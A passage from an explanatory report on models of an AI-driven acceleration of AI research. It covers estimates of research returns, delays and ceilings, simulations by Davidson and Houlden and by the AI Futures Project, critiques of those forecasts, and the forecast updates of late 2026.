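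An estimate of r based on pretraining alone is too low if it leaves out later improvements but counts the people who develop them as part of research effort. According to an analysis that Eth and Davidson cite, a single such improvement often helps as much in a particular area as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. The broader estimates of algorithmic progress largely correct for this omission, so applying Eth and Davidson's upward adjustment to them would count the same gains twice.

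Most estimates measure training efficiency, but what matters in the fully automated model is inference efficiency, or how much compute it takes to run an AI system. This mismatch could bias estimates of r in either direction. The figures for reinforcement learning measure neither kind of efficiency, since they concern how much experience a system needs to learn. Chan and colleagues want a measure that combines training and inference efficiency, but nobody yet knows how much weight each should have.

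Average growth rates can hide changes over time. Researchers who have only one average must assume progress was steady, although the arrival of models trained to reason at length may have sped it up.

### Experiments and data that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now teach researchers more than further analysis of the historical data, which leaves so much room for error. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If teams with four times as much compute made twice as much progress, the elasticity of discovery with respect to experiment compute would be about 0.5. Random assignment would keep the result from simply reflecting a company's habit of giving more chips to its best teams.

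Ho and Whitfill also propose training models with different algorithms at several scales, to see how often an improvement found in a small model still works in a large one. A third proposal is to vary algorithms and training data separately and measure how much each contributes. If better data explain most past progress, they would consider a software-driven explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce or select better data.

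The main difficulty is cost, because only a few companies can afford to test whether a method works at the scale of the largest training runs. Experiments with small teams also may not predict what happens when the research workforce grows a thousandfold.

AI companies could also publish records they probably already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for staff numbers broken down by seniority and by whether people are researchers or engineers, and for spending over time on experiments and on inference for research. They also want measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales and the training compute of models released since 2024, for which public estimates are uncertain. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form to officials and independent auditors.

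Regular reporting would help more than a single disclosure. One year's figures would improve estimates of the ratio of growth rates, but economists still couldn't estimate λ and β separately. Monthly figures over several years would give them a record more like Stockfish's, which they could use to estimate how quickly progress responds to changes in research effort.

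## Delays and limits that slow or end an acceleration

The basic model assumes that each discovery takes effect at once and that the same equation holds however far A rises. But AI companies improve their systems in rounds of research, training and testing, and some parts of a system are much harder to improve than others. An acceleration could therefore be slower than the model predicts, or end sooner, even if the estimates of r are right.

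### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Suppose that the yearly addition to A depends on A in any way at all, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years. Ord adds up these times to get the time A needs to climb from its starting level, A₀, to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) stays positive and the integral is finite, A has a singularity at t*. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at every date. For f(A) = k A^p, the integral is finite whenever p is above 1. Ord calls this exponent r.

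For Ord's example of A log A, the integral is infinite. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows double-exponentially. If A starts at 2 and squares itself every year, it reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion after five years. After ten years it has 309 digits but is still finite.

This could happen if A is the number of machine researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers it a narrow case because f(A) = A (log A)² already produces a singularity.

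With f(A) = A log A, a 1% rise in A always raises the yearly addition to A by more than 1%, so the loop meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration at every date. This elasticity is 1.14 at A = 1,000 and falls towards 1 as A grows. An elasticity above 1, measured over a few years, is evidence for an explosion, but Ord points out that economists cannot tell from it whether a singularity lies ahead.

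### Why the length of each round matters

Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI system to its successor, the generation time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ord's theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

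If the durations of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at that date. If the durations have a finite sum, infinitely many rounds fit within that time, and A passes every level unless it has an upper bound.

Ord illustrates the first condition with an example from Solomonoff. Machine researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing speed becomes infinite by the end of that time.

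If every round takes six months instead, four years contain only eight rounds, and even enormous gains per round cannot produce a singularity. If A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the first five rounds, and to about 10^52 by the eighth. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time measured in rounds, would reach infinity after one round.

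Shortening the rounds isn't enough if they shorten too slowly. In this table the first round always takes a year.

| Length of later rounds | Ten rounds | 1,000 rounds | Infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a year | 10 years | 1,000 years | Never |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year… | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | Never |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year… | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |

Doubling times can be misleading here because they can shrink even when the rounds don't get shorter. If A doubles in one six-month round and quadruples in the next, its doubling time has halved. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero indicates faster-than-exponential growth, but only a shrinking generation time can lead to a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

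### The basic model with a three-month delay

Li and colleagues put a delay into Jones's equation. In their version, the research workforce at time t runs on the software of D months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's frontier:

dA/dt = δ [K A(t−D)]^λ A(t)^(1−β)

If B stands for A^β, the equation simplifies to

dB/dt = constant × B(t−D)^r

where r is again the returns to research. During any period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values that are already in the past and finite, so B cannot become infinite. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r.

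When r exceeds 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r in each period D. With a three-month delay and the r of 1.39 from Chan and colleagues' example, this logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Burtsev finds the same limit in a separate model, where more research effort speeds up the amplification only until the delay becomes the constraint. Beyond that point, a company can go faster only by shortening the development cycle or strengthening the feedback.

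Even a short delay slows the acceleration substantially. If growth starts at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the example without a delay reaches its singularity after 16.65 months. In a numerical solution with D at three months, and with the workforce at its starting level until the first improvements arrive, A is only about ten times its starting value at 16.65 months. A 512-fold improvement takes about 31 months instead of 15.

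The result assumes that every improvement takes effect only after a delay. Some improvements, such as better instructions for the AI agents, could help almost at once. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a feedback loop that also includes instantaneous improvements. These could restore the singularity only if their effect were strong enough by itself.

### From human speed to machine speed, and then a plateau

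Generation times depend on the kind of improvement. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changed. Ord considers it very unlikely that the important rounds could become arbitrarily short. One reason, given by Trammell, is that some computations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

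If rounds have a minimum length and each improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

1. A grows exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. Machines take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

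Suppose that each round improves A by 50%, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before. With no minimum length, infinitely many rounds fit into 60 months, so A becomes infinite by then. If each round must take at least a month, A follows the same path for about 56 months, rising about 130-fold, and then grows by a steady 50% a month. At 60 months it is about 660 times its starting level.

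Ord lists several possible ceilings on AI progress. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts and could not predict every chaotic system. Progress might stop long before perfect reasoning, at the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data. Weaknesses in the first AI systems in the loop might stall it even earlier. Forecasters who assume that an explosion would end in perfect rationality may therefore greatly overestimate the resulting systems.

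A ceiling can be hard to see from a distance. In the simplest equation for growth towards a limit A*,

dA/dt = k A (1 − A/A*)

growth has lost only a tenth of its initial rate when A is a tenth of the way to the limit, and half of it at the halfway point. Jones's equation has no ceiling at all, because it makes progress harder by the same proportion at every level.

Burtsev's model includes a limit to what researchers can achieve within one technical approach. As they approach it, each advance makes the next one harder by a growing amount, and the strength of the feedback falls in proportion to the number of doublings left before the limit. Acceleration requires a strength above 1. Feedback that starts at 2 falls to this threshold halfway to the limit, and feedback that starts at 1.39 reaches it after 28% of the distance. A major new idea could move the limit and start another acceleration.

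Companies or governments could also impose limits. Li and colleagues consider a laboratory that moves some of its machine researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. In Chan and colleagues' example, moving a constant half of them makes the singularity take 2.6 times as long to arrive but does not prevent it. To prevent it, the laboratory has to keep raising the share, to 47% when A has grown tenfold and 85% when A has grown a thousandfold, which keeps progress exponential.

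None of these limits guarantees that progress would be slow enough to manage. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Growth spurts when AI improves only one part

Training and running an AI system involves several processes, and AI may be good at improving only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two necessary processes, whose efficiencies are A₁ and A₂. Since their computing costs add up, overall efficiency is given by

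1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only the second process, A can never exceed A₁, and each further improvement saves less.

Suppose the system needs 100 units of computing power, 99 of them for the second process. Suppose also that all research effort goes into the second process and is proportional to A, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. The returns to research are then 2, well above the usual threshold.

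| Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91 | 0.3 |

Growth more than triples and then falls to about a quarter of its original rate, although r in the second process never changes. An economist who measured the loop early in this spurt would correctly find a self-sustaining acceleration but might wrongly conclude that it would last. The acceleration would continue only if AI also began to improve the first process.

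A spurt can also end because one process has little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of what the chip can do, it can at most double in efficiency. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check a result with few resources, such as in making a trained model run faster, and least in designing new kinds of network, which may need large training runs to test.

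### Running out of ideas within reach

AI agents may also exhaust the improvements that they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly and can reach every apple. If z is the share of improvements within the agents' reach, the share that nobody has found yet is

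z e^(−a x_A − b x_H) + (1−z) e^(−b x_H)

Here x_A and x_H are spending on agents and on people, and a and b are the rates at which agents and people find improvements per dollar. The first term covers improvements that either can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose that agents can find only 40% of improvements, that they find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and that each $1 million of human work finds 63% of the improvements that remain. To get the most progress for its money, a laboratory should spend the first $179,000 on agents, which would find a third of all improvements. People would need about $405,000 to find as many. After that, an extra dollar finds more improvements if it is spent on people. However much the laboratory spent on agents, they would never find more than 40% of improvements, and people could find that many for about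 $511,000.

In this model, progress jumps once when a new agent arrives. People then make progress at the same proportional rate as before, until a stronger agent causes another jump. Cunningham and Shetty write that two agents aren't as good as two people, even though one agent can be as good as one person.

Cunningham and Shetty cite evidence from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them together cut training time by about 11%. In the NanoGPT speed contest, two of the contributions made with AI used standard programming techniques and brought gains of 1.2% and 0.9%, while a new optimisation method devised by people had cut training time by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents could find improvements equivalent to between a week and a month of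 professional work before getting stuck.

The range of problems AI systems can solve has since grown quickly, at least in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős, mostly the easiest, with some six hundred left. Li and colleagues report that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, and withdrew three a day later because of an error. Limits measured on one generation of systems can therefore go out of date within months, although a mathematical proof is easier to check than most ideas in AI research.

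The process can sustain itself if the improvements that agents find also extend the next generation's reach. For this to happen, the number of undiscovered improvements per unit of reach, just above the current level, multiplied by the reach each one adds, must exceed 1. If there are ten improvements per unit and each adds 0.12 units of reach, every generation gains more than the last. If each adds only 0.08, the gains shrink. The process could therefore continue while easy improvements are plentiful and stall where they become scarce, until people found enough of the harder ones to restart it.

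The model leaves out several ways people and agents help each other. A person's discovery can open up new improvements for agents to find, and agents make people more productive. Cunningham and Shetty add that companies release new systems so often that the separate jumps would probably look like smooth progress.

### Narrow and broad capability

Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the general usefulness of AI does not. The feedback loop requires systems that are good at finding better algorithms, even if they are bad at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which raises economic output.

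Narrow capability alone determines whether A accelerates. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how its response to A changes as A rises. Suppose each 1% rise in A raises A's growth rate by 0.2% but weakens broad capability's response to A by 0.3%. Compared with their growth rates at the start, once A has risen a thousandfold, A is growing four times as fast and broad capability half as fast.

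This could happen if better algorithms and more computing power were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising software, while other skills depended on data that companies lacked. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. But their best guess is that the response of capability to A has stayed roughly constant, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The index covers skills that benchmarks can test, so it is weaker evidence about other skills. Progress in a few skills might also spread to others, for example if an AI system discovered how to make models learn new skills from very few examples.

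Some measures can reach infinity without a great change in the world. An AI system that makes an error once in 100 hours of work has a mean time between failures of 100 hours. If it stops making errors, this figure becomes infinite, although its reliability has only risen to 100%. Ord argues that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon could do every task of the kinds METR tests, at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

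### How uncertain the date would be

Without delays or ceilings, the basic model gives a single date for the singularity. In the random version by Li and colleagues, each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, 1+h, and arrives after a random wait. The average wait gets shorter as A rises, by a constant factor with each improvement:

q = (1+h)^(−(λ−β))

If w is the average wait for the first improvement, the time to the singularity is

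w (e₀ + q e₁ + q² e₂ + …)

where e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are independent random numbers from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Adding their means and variances gives an average time of w/(1−q) and a standard deviation, as a fraction of that average, of √((1−q)/(1+q)).

The uncertainty thus depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones. The next table uses λ and β from Chan and colleagues' example, and every row starts at a pace equivalent to one doubling in 4.5 months.

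| Effect of each improvement on A | Average months to the singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Almost none |
| 10% rise | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold rise | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research. Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations account for most of a decade's measured gains, which suggests that large steps matter. Improvements of unequal size would make the date of the singularity even less predictable. If their sizes follow one particular long-tailed distribution, the time to the singularity has exactly a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

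As the singularity approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in months but not as a proportion of the time left. If every improvement doubles A, the 90% range for the time left always runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times the current average doubling time. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time therefore has to start while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this example, starting when machines take over the research would already be too late.

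All these ranges assume that r is known. Li and colleagues also ran the version without random waits, drawing r from a distribution that matches one published 90% interval, 0.73 to 2.09. In the 74% of cases where r exceeded 1, the median time to the singularity was 17.3 months, but it took more than five years in 15% of these cases and more than ten years in 7%. The average time is infinite because the singularity takes extremely long to arrive when r is barely above 1.

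### How late acceleration could be recognised

Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. They assumed a best case in which the observer sees each improvement as it arrives and knows both the initial pace and how much faster improvements would come if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide which is happening, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

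When improvements are small, the number needed is close to

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = (λ−β) ln(1+h)

The quantity ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. After n improvements, the two hypotheses differ by nℓ in the log arrival rate. The evidence for distinguishing them accumulates as the sum of the squares of these differences, so it grows in proportion to ℓ²n³. If ℓ is half as large, detecting the acceleration takes about 1.6 times as many improvements.

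| Effect of each improvement on A | Improvements needed | Total rise in A by then | Average months elapsed | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% rise | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold rise | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in small steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time before the singularity remains. If each improvement doubles A, the observer recognises it only after research has sped up more than tenfold. If each improvement raises A tenfold, the observer recognises it about a week before the singularity.

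Real observers would have a harder task in some ways, because they see papers and new models rather than every useful idea, and they don't know the initial pace exactly. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that not knowing the initial pace would by itself raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. People inside a company, however, could try to measure the feedback directly. Delays in training and deployment would also leave more time than the table shows, because there is no singularity when the delay is fixed.

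## Simulations of how fast progress could go

The earlier sections describe the conditions under which progress accelerates, but not when the acceleration would begin or how much progress would happen in a year. To estimate these, forecasters choose a value or range for every input and simulate progress step by step on a computer. Several of the most influential inputs are guesses, even though the results look like measurements.

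### Davidson's model of the whole economy

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model inspired many choices in later simulations. It has three constant-elasticity production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). The output of each time step determines the amount of capital, computing power and automation in the next.

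Davidson also estimated how much effective compute it would take to train AI that could do every task, based on estimates of the computation in a human brain. The model originally predicted such AI for 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

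Epoch AI's *GATE* kept both the wider economy and the comparison with the brain. Davidson and Houlden left out the economy, hardware research and partial automation to look more closely at software progress after full automation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, kept partial automation but used AI systems' performance on coding tasks instead of the comparison with the brain.

### A software explosion with four inputs

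Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts when an AI company automates all its research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Its stock of computing power stays fixed from then on. Research labour, L, and experiment compute, E, combine as

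R = L^α E^(1−α)

where α is the weight of labour. Labour grows in proportion to A, which here counts every software improvement by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. With E fixed, the idea-production function makes each doubling of A take 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before.

Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities that are easier to estimate. The first, p = λα, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research labour rises by 1%. The second is r = λα/β, the returns to labour alone. Each doubling then takes

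2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labour, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the immediate effect of the larger workforce. Davidson and Houlden cite an earlier survey in which five AI researchers' answers implied that software progress would become about 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when the researchers estimated each source of speed separately. The equation gives a speed-up of 15 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by only 2.8, because parallel work overlaps, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8, partly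 because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

The range for r comes from the computer-vision estimate and a series of adjustments for factors such as capability gains and fixed hardware.

The most speculative input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 operations, compared with an estimated 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore improve training efficiency about 10,000-fold. They then guess how far human learning is from the best possible. For instance, a brain sees very little data for its size, which might account for a factor of 10 to 100,000, and better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. Together, the guesses come to 4 to 14 factors of ten, but Davidson and Houlden lower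 the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as a year of progress.

As software approaches its limits, r falls by the same amount with every doubling, reaching zero at the limit. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, while one that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for 72% of them. Davidson and Houlden say this rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains require huge experiments, or hold up until software is close to its limits.

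### Three rounds by hand

This example sets every input in Davidson and Houlden's calculation to its middle value. They assume that software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take 11.4 days. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so 11 years of overall progress equal 22 years of software progress at the old pace, or 88 doublings, and r falls by 1.2/88, or 0.0136, with each doubling.

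1. A reaches 2 on day 11.4. The next doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), or 0.966, times as long, which is 11.0 days. r falls to 1.186.
2. A reaches 4 on day 22.4. The multiplier is now 0.968, so the next doubling takes 10.7 days. r falls to 1.173.
3. A reaches 8 on day 33.1. The multiplier is 0.970, and the next doubling takes 10.3 days. r falls to 1.159.

The doublings keep getting shorter until the 16th, which takes 8.6 days. By then r is below 1, and later doublings take longer. The 24th doubling, which completes three years' worth of overall progress, comes on day 224. By the end of the year, A has doubled about 35 times, equivalent to 4.4 years of progress.

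If software had kept improving at a constant eight times its old pace, the year would have contained 32 doublings, or four years of progress. In the central case, the feedback therefore adds only about a tenth to the progress from the initial speed-up.

The next table shows how many years' worth of overall progress each run makes in its fastest year, for different values of r and with the other two inputs at their middle values.

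| Initial speed-up | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 10.5 |

With r at 2.4, software covers most of the distance to its limits within a year even if the initial speed-up is small. The outcome then depends mainly on where those limits are.

### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden ran the procedure many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

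| Progress at the old pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the main result to a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. They conclude that progress could easily be three times as fast as before for a year and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. The last conclusion follows directly from an input that limits every run to at most 16 years of progress.

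In one variant, the company has to train each new system from scratch and uses some of its software gains to shorten the training. This barely changes the results. In another, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises from 17% to 32%, but Davidson and Houlden also gave this version a higher r and more distant limits, which they think explains the increase.

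The fixed stock of chips makes the simulation conservative, since a real company would probably keep buying more. But the simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments to 1, so a shortage of experiments never caps research effort. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

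### Coding, experiments and judgement

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the group's later model, which follows AI from partial automation of coding to superintelligence. It separates two skills that other models combine: coding, which lets a company carry out experiments faster, and "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments and learn from them.

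The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Human and machine coders divide up the tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.33 between tasks, so the tasks left to people severely limit the total. Coding labour then combines with experiment compute to give the rate at which the company gets through experiments, X. The elasticity here is about 0.87, which means that even unlimited coding labour can raise X only so far. Research effort is

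R = J X

where J is the average quality of research judgement, and A follows Jones's equation.

In the model, J is the factor by which judgement multiplies the value of each experiment. It is 1 for a typical researcher at a leading company and 3.7 for the best in a thousand, so each standard deviation of judgement multiplies J by about 1.5. AI systems replace the people whose judgement they surpass, starting with the weakest, so J rises slowly at first. Once AI has better judgement than everyone, J rises as fast as the AI improves. The model then extrapolates far beyond the human range. At nine standard deviations above the typical researcher, J is about 45, and nobody knows whether judgement can be that much better.

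J matters so much because it multiplies the value of every experiment, so a shortage of chips doesn't limit its effect. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies J by 2^m. With hardware fixed, once faster coding no longer helps, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β). Growth then accelerates if m is larger than β, which is the same condition as for a fully automated laboratory, with m in place of λ.

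With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, 38% of runs met this condition. In the median run, if only judgement was improving, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took 20% longer than the last, which implies that m was about 0.8 times β. Many runs still reached superintelligence because the model also includes growth in computing power. The forecasters based their estimate of how fast judgement improves on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures, so the evidence for m is indirect.

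### Precise dates from guessed inputs

The model behind *AI 2027* was simpler. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, objected that its simulations looked rigorous but had little theory or data behind them. Much of the critique concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In one version of the forecast, the horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

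These doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Whatever its starting value, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, and reaches any length a superhuman coder might need before then. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The forecasters gave no uncertainty range for the 10% figure, and titotal found their arguments for it weak.

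In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters accepted part of this criticism. They wrote that correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic moved one median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. But they rejected the view that people should ignore such models when making decisions. Someone deciding whether to start a long degree, for instance, has to assume something about the future of AI, and they argued that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. They compared their work to war games, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects a war to follow the script.

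They also defended faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish how sharply, and the forecast depends on that. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that in the AI Futures Project's later model, the sharpness of the bend alone could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

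Writing for METR, Thomas Kwa built a model with 8 parameters instead of 33 to see which conclusions would survive. It leaves out time horizons and research judgement, and people always keep some of the tasks. With f as the automated share, H as the number of human researchers and C as computing power, progress follows

dA/dt = (H/(1−f))^a C^c A^(1−β)

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating 99% of tasks puts 100 times as much human labour into each of those that remain. In the simulations, the median date for 99% automation was 2032. Most runs had 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, with no singularity.

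Most of that increase comes from chips. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, a is about 0.2, so the hundredfold concentration of human labour raises research output only about 2.6-fold. The date depends most on β and on how quickly automation increases as AI improves. METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses, and Kwa could not test the model on earlier data because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

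Kwa's model and more complex ones agree, which gives some support to the view that AI could automate most AI research by the mid-2030s, but little to any particular year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that changes to the modelling contributed more to this shift than new evidence about AI. A range produced by varying a single model's inputs doesn't account for errors in the model itself. Publishing the equations does at least let critics find mistakes, as titotal did, which is much harder with a forecast based on intuition.

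### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred the data on programmer speedup to time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon full automation would require.

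Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (about 2^0.8). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

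All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

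| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

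The simple extrapolation of research judgement gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes that automation will not speed up progress any further, so the forecast depends more on the current pace than on future feedback. The full model gives an earlier date, partly because it includes further automation and partly because its remaining runs start with better AI judgement. When Lifland and colleagues also required the effect to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because the runs that fit both figures generally have slower growth. The strength of the feedback matters more after 2027, when the balance between m and β determines how quickly superhuman researchers lead to superintelligence.

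The runs selected to match the November estimate come from a small part of the model's original range, and if the equations are wrong, those runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. Their new dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

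Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that evidence about the automation of AI research is little help in predicting whether AI will go on to match top experts in other fields. AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data it needs to do so. In describing its model, the AI Futures Project itself calls the link between research ability and general ability "very rough".

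In 2025, Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimates of r from computer chess, and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, a tenfold improvement would be one year's worth of progress, compared with the 6 to 16 years available in their simulation.

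## How strong the feedback is now

The forecasts of November 2026 relied heavily on one finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A doubled pace can come from a feedback loop that will soon fade, one that will settle at the higher speed, or one that will keep accelerating. To tell which, economists need to know how much each improvement in AI adds to research, and companies publish very little about that.

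### How a weak loop can double the pace

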